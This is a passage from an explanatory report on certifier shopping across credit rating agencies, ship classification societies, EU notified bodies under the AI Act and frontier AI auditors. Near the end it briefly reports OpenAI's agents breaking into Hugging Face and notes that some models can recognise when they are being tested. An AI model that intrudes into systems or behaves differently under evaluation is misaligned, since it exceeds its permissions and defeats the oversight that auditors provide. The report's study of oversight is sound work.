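| Pass rate if it assessed all 400 | 55% | 72.5% |

Certifier A looks lenient because the weak products went elsewhere, an effect called selection bias. An analyst who could tell strong products from weak ones could compare A and B within each group. But people rely on certifiers because they can't easily judge quality themselves, and manufacturers may choose between A and B using facts the analyst never sees.

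### The same case judged by two certifiers

If two agencies give the same bond different grades, differences between bonds can't be the reason. This comparison needs cases with two opinions on matching scales. Its main flaw is that the client usually decides which cases get a second opinion and whether anybody sees it.

Richard Cantor and Frank Packer found that smaller agencies rated US corporate bonds higher on average than Moody's and S&P did. The smaller agencies might have had looser scales, or issuers that expected a low rating from a smaller agency might not have asked for one.

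Selection alone can create a large gap. Suppose a third agency is exactly as strict as Moody's, but the difference between their honest ratings of a bond has a standard deviation of one notch. If issuers hire the third agency only when it would give the higher rating, its published ratings will be 0.8 of a notch higher than Moody's on average.

In *Multiple ratings and credit standards*, Cantor and Packer (1995) tested the two explanations on ratings from the end of 1993 and found that selection accounted for less than half of the gap. The published version, *Differences of opinion and selection bias in the credit rating industry* (1997), reported "only limited evidence of selection bias". Looser scales therefore explained most of the difference, contrary to some industry claims. This result shows a problem with rules that treat the same letter grade from different agencies as equal, though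 it doesn't prove catering.

Cantor and Packer found no evidence that companies used the smaller agencies to clear regulatory hurdles. A company's age and size predicted whether it sought a third rating, but disagreement between Moody's and S&P did not. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann later studied bonds from 2002 to 2007, 40 to 60 per cent of which had a Fitch rating as well as ratings from Moody's and S&P. Their evidence, in *Tiebreaker Certification and Multiple Credit Ratings* (2009), supported only the regulatory explanation. Issuers' reasons may have changed between the periods.

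Even a large comparison may not settle which agency is stricter. In 2003 the consultancy NERA compared agencies' records over ten years, including their ratings of the same structured deals. When several agencies downgraded a residential mortgage security at different times, S&P was more likely than Fitch or Moody's to have downgraded it first. That could mean S&P was stricter, or that its original rating had been too generous. Moody's, which had paid for the study, said it showed "real and substantive differences". But other agencies found support in it too, according to GlobalCapital's *Rating Agencies Glean Favorable Facts From Report*. Mark Adelson of Nomura called it "disappointingly inconclusive".

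### Random allocation and test files

If cases are assigned at random to two certifiers, both receive a similar mix and their pass rates can be compared. The analyst needs only a record of the assignments and results, but it must cover many cases. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 80 and 90 per cent, each certifier must judge about 200 cases. Detecting a difference between refusal rates of 3 and 6 per cent takes about 750 cases each.

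Random allocation hardly exists where clients choose their certifiers. Introducing it may also change the behaviour under study, since a certifier with no client to lose can be stricter without losing business, as some of Gujarat's audit firms were. Certifiers sometimes allocate files almost randomly among their own reviewers, for example by giving each file to whoever is free, but this only allows a comparison of reviewers within one firm.

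Sending identical fake files to several certifiers, as the reporters did with the fictitious hip, tests them while they are still trying to win clients. A regulator would need convincing files and legal authority to use them. The method's main flaw is that a regulator can rarely send enough files. A body that approves 30 per cent of unsafe devices still has a 17 per cent chance of refusing five unsafe test files in a row. The regulator would also have to send some safe files, because otherwise a body that refused everything would look perfect. It could avoid the deception by asking several bodies to review a real file openly, but they would probably take more care than usual.

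### Ships inspected after certification

An independent inspector can check products that a certifier has approved, as the colleges did with their back-checks in Gujarat. The inspector needs access soon after the approval, before the product changes much. The main flaw is that inspectors usually pick risky cases rather than random ones, so certifiers with riskier clients look worse.

Shipping has the most developed example. Under an agreement called the Paris MoU, European and Canadian authorities inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain those with serious deficiencies. In 2025 they carried out 16,474 inspections and detained ships 688 times, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A detention counts against the ship's classification society if inspectors hold the society responsible for a deficiency. In 2019 this happened in 80 of 526 detentions, by the Paris MoU's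 count.

The authorities publish each society's record over three years. They set an allowable detention rate, p, of 2 per cent of inspections, and calculate two limits from the number of inspections, N:

upper limit = Np + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(Np(1 − p))

lower limit = Np − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(Np(1 − p))

A society with more detentions than the upper limit has low performance, one with fewer than the lower limit has high performance, and the rest are medium. The figure 1.645 corresponds to 95 per cent certainty that luck doesn't explain the result. The Bulgarian Register of Shipping had 273 inspections, so Np is 5.46 and the limits are 9.8 and 1.2. It had 11 detentions, which puts it in the low-performance group.

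The table shows some results from the Paris MoU's *Recognized Organization Performance Table 2023-2025* (2026), which applies until July 2027. The detention rates are calculated from its figures.

| Society | Inspections | Detentions held against it | Rate | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Bureau of Shipping | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% | High |
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% | High |
| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% | High |
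| Turkish Lloyd | 325 | 3 | 0.92% | Medium |
| Isthmus Bureau of Shipping | 214 | 7 | 3.3% | Medium |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% | Low |
| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping | 106 | 6 | 5.7% | Low |

The 2 per cent allowance is generous, since the average detention rate in 2025 was 0.43 per cent. A society with 10,000 inspections could have 176 detentions, about four times the average rate, and still reach the high group.

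The calculation is also not very informative for small societies. Intermaritime Certification Services is in the high group after 78 inspections without a detention, but if its true detention rate were 2 per cent, it would have had a 21 per cent chance of having none. For 2012 to 2014, the Indian Register of Shipping had no detentions in 73 inspections but received only a medium grade. Its lower limit was below zero, as its *Circular No 23* explains, so no record could have earned it a high grade.

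Differences between fleets are a more serious problem. In 2025 inspectors detained general cargo ships in 6.8 per cent of inspections and container ships in 2.0 per cent, counting detentions for any reason. A strict society with many old cargo ships could therefore look worse than a lenient one with new container ships. But ship type alone is unlikely to explain the whole range of societies' rates, because the Bulgarian Register's rate is 28 times DNV's. The age and upkeep of the ships could explain some of the rest.

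The method will change in July 2027, according to the Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation*. Societies with a detention rate below the average will be in the high group, and those with at least twice the average will be in the low group. Inspectors will link each serious deficiency to a certificate, and it will count against whichever society issued or endorsed that certificate. They will no longer judge whether the society was responsible. This removes a possible source of inconsistency, but some damage that happened after a society's last survey will also count against it.

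### Defaults at the same grade

Investors can judge how strict a rating agency is by how many of its BBB bonds default, though they can't check directly whether any one bond deserved its rating. A fair comparison between agencies needs a common definition of default, a long record and many borrowers. Investors would need about 2,300 borrowers rated at the same grade by each agency to have a four-in-five chance of telling a 1 per cent default rate from a 2 per cent one. Even that figure assumes defaults are independent, but in practice they cluster in recessions.

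The main flaw, besides the wait, is that borrowers with the same grade still differ in risk. Two agencies may set the same minimum standard for BBB, but if most of one agency's BBB clients barely meet it, more of them will default.

US disclosure rules make a rough comparison possible by requiring each registered rating agency to publish tables covering the past one, three and ten years. For each starting grade, the tables show what share of ratings ended in default, moved to another grade, or stopped because the debt was repaid or the agency withdrew the rating.

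Transitions, or moves between grades, can reveal leniency before defaults do. An agency whose initial ratings are too generous should later downgrade more often than it upgrades. But it can hide its leniency by refusing to downgrade, and Griffin and Nickerson suspected this of the agencies that rated CLOs in 2020. It can also withdraw ratings from troubled borrowers, so a low default rate is weaker evidence of strictness if the agency withdrew many ratings.

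Researchers can remove most differences between clients by looking only at borrowers that both agencies rated. If the borrowers that agency B rated higher than agency A did later default as often as A's grade implied, B was probably too lenient. Borrowers with two ratings may still be unusual, for the reasons Cantor and Packer studied.

### Refusals by notified bodies

Notified bodies are much harder to compare using public data. The European Commission's regular survey, which the Austrian National Public Health Institute runs, gives the total number of refusals across all bodies. It doesn't name the bodies or show how many applications manufacturers withdrew.

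A single body can account for most refusals. By the end of February 2026, the 19 bodies that assess diagnostic tests had refused 145 of 3,723 applications. One body issued 127 of those refusals, and the other 18 bodies issued 18 between them. The first body may be very strict, attract very weak applications or count refusals differently.

Differences in counting affect refusal figures. The cumulative total of refusals under the main device regulation fell from 1,157 in August 2025 to 918 in October, which is possible only if somebody changed how they count. For June 2025, the institute's presentation of that month's results gives both 817 and 1,115, and a later one also gives 727. Some bodies list withdrawal by the customer as a reason for refusing an application.

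Under the main regulation, notified bodies most often refuse applications because the device is outside their designation or the application is incomplete, and these reasons also have little to do with strictness. Reasons such as unmet requirements or unresolved faults appear only within an "other" category, which accounts for 109 of the 524 recorded. The survey also leaves out what happens before an application, so a strict body that warns weak manufacturers not to apply records no refusal.

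Publishing each body's refusals would therefore not be enough to rank the bodies, because the problem with certifiers A and B would recur. The most useful records would cover either the same device submitted to two bodies or independent reviews of randomly chosen files. Eudamed may eventually provide the first kind. The European Commission's proposed joint assessments could support a ranking only if the teams chose the files at random and judged them all by the same standard.

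### Who would use a public ranking

Hospitals and small investors would probably learn more from a reliable ranking than certifiers' clients would, because clients often already know which certifiers are lenient. CLO managers can simulate the ratings they would get, and a consultant who has taken 50 devices through certification has a fair idea of what each notified body accepts. The ranking could still help a manufacturer with a weak implant find a lenient notified body.

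In shipping, port authorities act on how well classification societies, which certify ships, perform. A society's performance level affects the risk profile of the ships it certifies, and riskier ships face more inspections. The International Chamber of Shipping's *Shipping Industry Flag State Performance Table* (2022), the industry's own assessment of countries' ship registers, also draws on the lists of high-performing societies. The Polish Register of Shipping, one of these societies, announced its "High Performance" rank as good news, which suggests that it expects clients to care.

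The list will push shipowners toward stricter societies only if using a lenient one costs them more than it saves. Suppose a lenient society saves an owner $50,000 a year in repairs, but its poor record leads to $20,000 in extra inspections and delays. The owner will use the list to find that society. If insurers and cargo owners also start charging $40,000 more for ships with its certificates, the total cost rises to $60,000, and the owner will use the list to find a stricter society instead.

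Medical devices currently look more like the first case. Every certificate is equally valid, and patients rarely know which body issued it. A ranking would be more likely to favour strict bodies if hospitals used it when buying devices, or if national authorities checked devices from poorly ranked bodies more often.

A table of refusal rates would mainly help manufacturers see how likely each body was to approve them, whereas hospitals could use a table of later failures to see which certificates deserved less trust. From 2027 the Paris MoU will list societies alphabetically within each performance group, to stress that the list exists only to help target inspections. Owners will still see which societies are in the low group, but the list will no longer rank them within it.

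Regulators could directly remove the advantage of using a lenient credit rating agency. If an agency's BBB bonds consistently defaulted as often as other agencies' BBB− bonds, insurance regulators could set capital requirements for its BBB ratings as if they were BBB−. An insurer then could not lower its capital requirement by seeking out that agency's more generous ratings, even if everybody knew the agency was lenient.

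## AI providers and EU notified bodies

The AI Act, a 2024 EU law, requires an outside assessment of some high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. The provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, usually chooses and pays the notified body, as a device manufacturer does. Nobody can yet compare how strictly notified bodies assess AI, because companies won't need certificates from these bodies until December 2027 at the earliest.

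### Which AI systems need a notified body

An AI system can count as high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. The Act lists eight areas of use, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. It also classifies AI as high-risk if the AI is a product, or a safety component of one, and another EU law requires an outside assessment of that product. Many medical devices fall into this group.

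In seven of the eight areas, providers check their own systems, so a company that sells software for ranking job applicants has no notified body to shop for. The exception is biometrics, which here means systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by physical traits or infer their emotions. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of the rule, the procedure for these systems depends on harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A provider that has fully applied the standards can check its own system or hire a notified body. A provider that hasn't, or that has no standards to apply, must hire one. (The Commission can also issue "common specifications" to fill in for missing standards.)

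| Type of system | Who assesses it | Can the provider choose the notified body? |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric, standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body | Yes, or use none |
| Biometric, standards missing or not fully applied | A notified body | Usually |
| Biometric, for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, if it needs outside assessment | A public authority | No |
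| Biometric, built on the provider's own general-purpose model or part of a very large online platform, if it needs outside assessment | A notified body acting for the Commission | No |
| Any of the other seven areas | The provider | None needed |
| AI in a product that needs outside assessment | Usually the product's notified body | Yes |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gave the Commission a role in choosing notified bodies. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts the assessment to a notified body and can take the work away if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the body directly.

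This is close to the assignment system that the US Senate voted for in 2010, because the assessed company pays but doesn't choose its assessor. But it applies only when the same company, or group of companies, develops both the biometric system and the general-purpose model underneath it, or when the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. A company that builds a similar system on somebody else's model can still choose its own notified body.

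For AI in products, the product's own law sets the assessment procedure, and several of these laws let the manufacturer choose between procedures. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch et al., 2026) pointed out that some of the procedures include no audit of the company's quality system. A manufacturer could therefore avoid a demanding part of the assessment without changing its notified body. The omnibus closed much of this gap by requiring an assessment of the quality system under every procedure.

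Some product laws let manufacturers do without a notified body if they follow harmonised standards. The omnibus keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

### Leaving a notified body that objects

Suppose a company sells software that infers shoppers' emotions from video. Its notified body says that the training data included too few older people and that it will probably refuse a certificate. The company wants to try another notified body.

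Every application must include a written declaration that the company has not filed the same application with any other notified body, according to a copy of Annex VII on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Medical device law has a similar ban on parallel applications. Read literally, the declaration would also stop a company from ever taking the same file to a second body, but it probably means only that no other application may be pending.

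A notified body that refuses a certificate must inform the national authority responsible for that body, as well as the other notified bodies, according to Springlex's copy of *Article 45 Information obligations of notified bodies* (2024). But the article does not cover applications withdrawn before a decision. A company can therefore withdraw its application and apply to a second body, leaving that body to discover for itself any problem the first one found.

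| Step | Medical devices | Biometric AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a body | Any body designated for the type of device | Any body designated for the type of system, unless an authority or the Commission takes over |
| Applying to two bodies at once | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Withdrawing before a decision | The old body tells the others, and the manufacturer tells the new one | No specific duty to tell other bodies |
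| Being refused | The refusal goes on a public record, and the manufacturer tells the new body | The body tells its authority and the other bodies |
| Moving an existing certificate | A written agreement divides responsibility between the bodies | No specific rules |
| Buying advice from the body | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The missing rule on withdrawals is the most serious gap, because a company can usually see a refusal coming. Under Annex VII, if a notified body refuses a system because of its training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying for a new assessment. This requirement is stricter than anything in device law and resembles the rule for shipowners who change classification society. But the emotion software company could avoid retraining by withdrawing before the refusal.

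AI in medical devices is better protected against certifier shopping because the AI Act requires it to go through the medical device procedure, where the device rules on withdrawals, refusals and transfers apply. The gap therefore matters most for biometrics, where providers have no other product law to follow.

Under the AI Act, a notified body must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, and it may not sell consultancy that would compromise its judgement. These rules address conflicts of interest such as ownership or paid advice, but a body that follows them can still fear losing a client. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers.

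### Few notified bodies and later deadlines

The European Commission must publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies, according to its *Article 35* page. Public reports from 2026 seem to give no total for the AI Act, but they suggest the number is very small.

In March 2026, DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced that it was the first certifier accredited for biometric AI under the Act. The Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for all three kinds of biometric system. Accreditation is evidence of competence, but a national authority must still notify the certifier to the Commission and the other member states before the certifier can issue certificates. DEKRA didn't mention that step in its announcement, so the announcement doesn't prove that any notified body was ready.

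Many governments were slow to set up the authorities that notify these bodies. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU*, most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* reports that Germany's upper house did not clear the law implementing the Act until July 2026. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* describes similar delays for bodies that want to assess AI in medical devices.

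In response, the omnibus postponed the duties. The rules for the eight listed areas now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those for AI in products from 2 August 2028, a delay of one year. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) give late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons.

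It also made designation easier. A body that already works under several product laws needs to apply only once for designation under the AI Act. Where a product law allows it, a body can use a single application to seek designation under both that law and the AI Act. Meanwhile, notified bodies for products such as medical devices may assess the AI in those products if their authority has checked their independence and their competence in AI. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

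The recitals describe this temporary power as lasting 18 months, which would end it about six months before the duties for products begin. The article sets a deadline only for applying and doesn't specify whether a body can continue to assess AI while it waits for an answer. If authorities follow the recitals and process applications slowly, manufacturers could have fewer bodies to choose from when they need them.

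The total number of notified bodies will also overstate how many a provider can choose from. Each designation lists the types of AI that a body may assess, using codes for the product or biometric use and for the technology. A provider of face recognition software needs a body with codes for both remote identification and systems that process images. There could be 20 notified bodies for AI, of which only three can accept that provider's application.

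### Medical devices and the AI Act

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the medical device rules. The proposal would also move medical devices to the part of the AI Act's list where most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly. The omnibus moved machinery there, and the Commission must now write matching AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. The omnibus left medical devices where they were, pending the December proposal.

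If the proposal passed, manufacturers would still choose notified bodies under the device rules, so the safeguards against shopping wouldn't change. But the bodies would no longer need a separate designation for AI, so more of them could assess AI devices. Some might lack the staff to do it well unless device law added its own test of competence. Until lawmakers decide, device bodies have a reason to delay applying for an AI designation they may not need.

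### Whether notified bodies will compete on leniency

There are no certificates to study, so any forecast of how providers and notified bodies will behave has to be inferred from the rules and from what happened in other markets.

Providers will probably find it hard to shop around at first. If biometric standards are still missing in December 2027, every provider of a new biometric system will need an outside assessment, and there may be only a few notified bodies. Long waits would weaken a provider's threat to switch to another body, as with medical devices. Notified bodies that assess products will also be busy with the medical device deadlines of 2027 and 2028.

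But a strict notified body could still lose work because of when the duties take effect. Systems already on the market when the duties begin don't have to comply until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The recitals extend this exemption to new units of the same model. The emotion software company could therefore avoid an assessment by releasing its product in November 2027 and not changing the design significantly afterwards. A shortage of notified bodies may also lead lawmakers to postpone the duties again, as they repeatedly did for medical devices.

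Without common standards, the bodies' judgements will also differ. Suppose five bodies must decide how often a face recognition system may match the wrong person. The limits they set in good faith average 1 per cent of searches, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. A provider that finds the most lenient of the five can, on average, pass with an error rate of 1.23 per cent. If a common standard cut the standard deviation to 0.05 points, that figure would fall to 1.06 per cent. Standards could therefore remove much of the benefit of shopping, provided they set measurable limits and don't just require companies to document their choices.

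Notified bodies may also differ because national authorities use different tests to appoint them. Jacobs and colleagues report that neither the EU nor the member states had decided which accreditation standard applies to notified bodies for biometric AI. The European network of accreditation bodies recommends that they meet a standard for product certifiers, but its advice isn't binding. The Commission has planned guidelines on the skills notified bodies need and how authorities should designate them, according to a document on IPEX, a website where EU parliaments share papers. If the guidelines come late, authorities will appoint the first bodies without them.

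Once standards exist, a biometric provider that fully applies them can check its own system. Notified bodies will then compete with self-assessment as well as with one another. A device manufacturer that leaves a strict body must normally find another, but a biometric provider may not need one. Self-assessment avoids the certifier's fee and the risk of refusal, so a body that demands much more than the standards require could lose clients even without a lenient rival. The provider also first judges for itself whether it has fully applied the standards, and an authority might not question that judgement until the system is on sale.

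Some providers will still want a certificate because their customers trust it. DEKRA called early certification a "competitive differentiator" in its announcement. Strong insurers sought the same kind of advantage when they paid for a second rating from S&P. Demand for trusted certificates could reward strict bodies if buyers such as banks and airports learned which bodies were strict. But a buyer that only needs proof of compliance has no reason to prefer a strict body's certificate.

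Notified bodies are more likely to compete on leniency as their number grows and waiting times fall. AI providers may also have more opportunities to switch bodies than device manufacturers do, because a substantial change to a system requires a new assessment unless the provider planned the change and documented it in the original assessment. A company that often releases major new versions would be a valuable repeat client, and each release would give it a chance to leave a strict body.

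The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas of use. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A continuing shortage of capacity would therefore leave software for hiring, education and other sensitive uses without outside assessment.

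## Frontier AI developers and their auditors

The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, don't need a notified body's certificate for the models themselves. But new laws and voluntary promises give a role to frontier auditors, which are outside organisations that check these developers' models or safety practices.

### Who pays, who licenses and who sees the report

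The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In July 2026 the law firm DLA Piper (2026) called the Act the only US AI law that required outside audits. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor needs relevant experience but does not need a licence.

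The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has published a plan for managing catastrophic risks and followed it. The developer sets the plan's risk thresholds, so it can make the audit easier to pass by writing an undemanding plan. Rating agencies likewise choose the methods that the SEC checks them against.

California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to write criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", but no company has to hire one. The second, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires anyone who audits AI companies' compliance with state law to register from 2029. The state publishes the register but doesn't endorse the auditors on it.

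The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks developers of the riskiest models to have independent outsiders evaluate those models. A developer can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 working days.

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common way of testing, and leaves the companies to meet and agree on standards.

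Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with much the same access as its employees. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first. It then gave access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

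In all these schemes the developer chooses its auditor, but the schemes differ in who pays, who licenses the auditor and who learns of a bad result.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who licenses the auditor | Who sees an adverse report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | The developer | Nobody | The state and the public, with redactions |
| California | The company, if it wants an audit | The state registers auditors and will designate some as experts | The company |
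| EU code of practice | Not specified | Nobody | The European Commission |
| White House accord | Not specified | Nobody | A committee of the company's board |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic pays Accenture, but some nonprofits may use their own funds | Nobody | The public, for METR's assessments of Anthropic |

The state laws, the code and the accord don't limit when a developer may dismiss its auditor. They also don't require the developer to announce the change, whereas a US listed company must do so when it replaces its financial auditor.

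### The case for competing private overseers

The best-known argument for letting AI companies choose among private overseers comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. They propose that governments set the results they want, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Competition would give the regulators a reason to invent cheaper and better ways of checking AI.

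Hadfield and Clark recognise that regulators could also compete by being lenient. As a safeguard, they propose that the government judge regulators by outcomes and be able to withdraw the licence of one whose clients cause too much harm. A regulator that was lenient to keep one client would then risk losing its whole business.

This works only if the government can observe the outcomes soon enough. The Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property in a single incident. Suppose each developer has a 1 per cent chance of such a disaster each year under a strict regulator, and a 2 per cent chance under a lenient one. If each regulator has three clients, the strict one has an 86 per cent chance of going five years without a disaster, and the lenient one has a 74 per cent chance. A government that waited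 for disasters would usually be unable to tell which regulator was stricter.

Smaller incidents are more frequent, and Illinois will require developers to report serious ones within 72 hours. But if the government judged a regulator by its clients' reports, the regulator would look better when clients concealed incidents. The government could instead repeat a sample of each regulator's checks, though it would then need some of the expertise that the proposal was meant to let it do without.

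No enacted law follows the whole proposal. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would come closer by having the government license the auditors that developers hire, according to DLA Piper. California's designation scheme resembles it in form, but the state will assess an auditor's expertise, methods and independence. When deciding whether to end a designation, the state can consider conflicts of interest or poor work, but the law doesn't mention harm caused by the auditor's clients. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission on AI standards and safety. The final law has no such commission, and each applicant proposes the tests and measures it will use.

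### Choosing among a few auditors

A developer can freely choose its auditor, which is the first condition for shopping, but few auditors are qualified. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The shortage may not last, because accountancy firms and consultancies can enter the market. In Illinois, an auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier AI safety, which a large consultancy could gain fairly easily. California's fees may discourage small nonprofits. The state agency estimated that the 2025 version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors shared that cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000.

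Developers gain more from shopping for an auditor when standards are unsettled. One auditor may consider it enough for a developer to monitor most of its internal AI agents, while another may require it to monitor all of them. The developer may prefer the first auditor even if both are honest.

### Payment and a small number of clients

The second condition, payment by the assessed firm, also holds in Illinois. The ban on fees that depend on the result removes the auditor's most direct incentive to be lenient, because it gets paid for a critical report too. But the developer hires an auditor every year, so a critical report could still cost the auditor its future fees. Paying credit rating agencies upfront has the same weakness.

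The small number of clients makes this worse. Suppose each developer is worth $10 million in future profits to its auditor, and a critical report would certainly lose that client. A lenient report has a 10 per cent chance of being exposed, in which case the auditor would lose all its clients. An auditor with 20 clients would expect to lose $20 million by being lenient and $10 million by being strict. With five clients, the expected loss from leniency falls to $5 million, which is less than the loss from being strict. If three auditors shared the six companies that signed the accord equally, each would have two clients and an expected loss from leniency of $2 million. In this example, adding auditors weakens the incentive to be honest, as it can when rating agencies divide a market of fixed size.

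An auditor with plenty of other business has more reputation to protect, which is an argument for using a large firm such as Accenture. But *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose much more than its evaluation fee by upsetting Anthropic. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Illinois's ban on financial interests might cover such a partnership, but the Act doesn't define "financial interests".

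Some evaluators do not charge the developers they evaluate. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic was discussing trials with nonprofits that would pay for their own work. Donations protect an evaluator from pressure over fees but may limit how much it can do. In a vendor comment published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs put METR's team at Anthropic at six people. He thought they would spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's documents.

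Government evaluators don't need the developer's money. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. But such agreements depend on the developers' cooperation, and a government may have reasons to be lenient with a national industry. It may also be secretive. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the unpublished rules for a voluntary government review of frontier models.

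### Unfavourable reports that nobody publishes

The third condition is that a firm can hide unfavourable opinions. Illinois makes this difficult once an audit is complete. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish it and send it to the state. It can redact trade secrets and security details but must generally describe what it removed and why.

A developer could still drop its auditor before receiving an unfavourable report. Suppose an auditor concludes in a draft that the developer broke its own safety plan. The developer then ends the contract and hires another auditor, which produces a more favourable report. The duty to publish begins when the developer receives the audit report, so it would probably not cover the draft. The second auditor has no duty to speak to the first, and the Act lets developers impose confidentiality requirements on auditors. A developer could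 also pay for a private trial audit before deciding whom to hire for the official one, much as bond issuers collect preliminary ratings.

The other schemes publish less. In California, a registered auditor must describe any gaps in the evidence it could see, but the report goes to the company, and neither law requires anyone to publish it. Under the accord, reports go to an independent committee of the company's directors, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The committee can insist that managers fix a problem, but outsiders may never learn of it. In contrast, Anthropic has said METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

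### Quality that outsiders can't see

The fourth condition, that quality is hard to observe, applies to frontier AI auditing at least as much as to credit rating. Investors can eventually count how many AAA bonds default. But an AI developer with weak safeguards may go years without a disaster, so outsiders can't easily judge from its safety record whether its auditor was lenient.

Testing the released model reveals only part of the risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have prevented an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Developers also use models internally before release, and the risk depends partly on how well they monitor that use. Some models can also recognise when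 they are being tested. Apollo Research is an evaluator and would gain work from deeper assessments, but the Hugging Face incident supports its argument.

### An audit without a pass mark

The fifth condition, that users need the certificate more than the information, is currently the weakest. Illinois requires developers to have an audit, but it doesn't require a favourable result before they release a product, as EU device law does. Most readers of the audit report want to learn about the risk and, unlike insurers, have no capital rule to satisfy.

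Developers still have reasons to want a good report. Customers and investors may read it, and the attorney general could use it as evidence that a developer broke its own plan. But the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company the law covers. The same limit applies to skipping the audit, so a developer that feared a very damaging report might prefer to pay the penalty.

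Under California's SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system to a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case, though not conclusive. A company that wanted an audit mainly for use in court would have an incentive to look for a lenient auditor. The incentive would be much stronger if governments or insurers refused to deal with any developer that lacked a favourable audit.

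### Access and the disputes so far

S&P and Moody's can rate a company's bonds without being hired, partly because listed companies publish their accounts. Frontier AI auditors depend much more on the company they assess. Only the developer can show them how it trained a model, what its staff knew about a problem or how it uses the model internally. Even an evaluator that takes no fee therefore risks not being invited back if it is critical.

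In Illinois, the developer must give its auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The developer may need these restrictions to protect valuable secrets, but they also make it harder for an auditor to prove later that it saw a problem.

There seems to be no documented case of a frontier developer replacing a critical auditor with a more lenient one, or of an auditor losing work for refusing to give a favourable report. This is weak evidence about future behaviour, since the first compulsory audits in Illinois are not due until 2028.

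In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. The public evidence doesn't show who is right, but an evaluator will learn less if employees think they could lose their jobs for talking to it.

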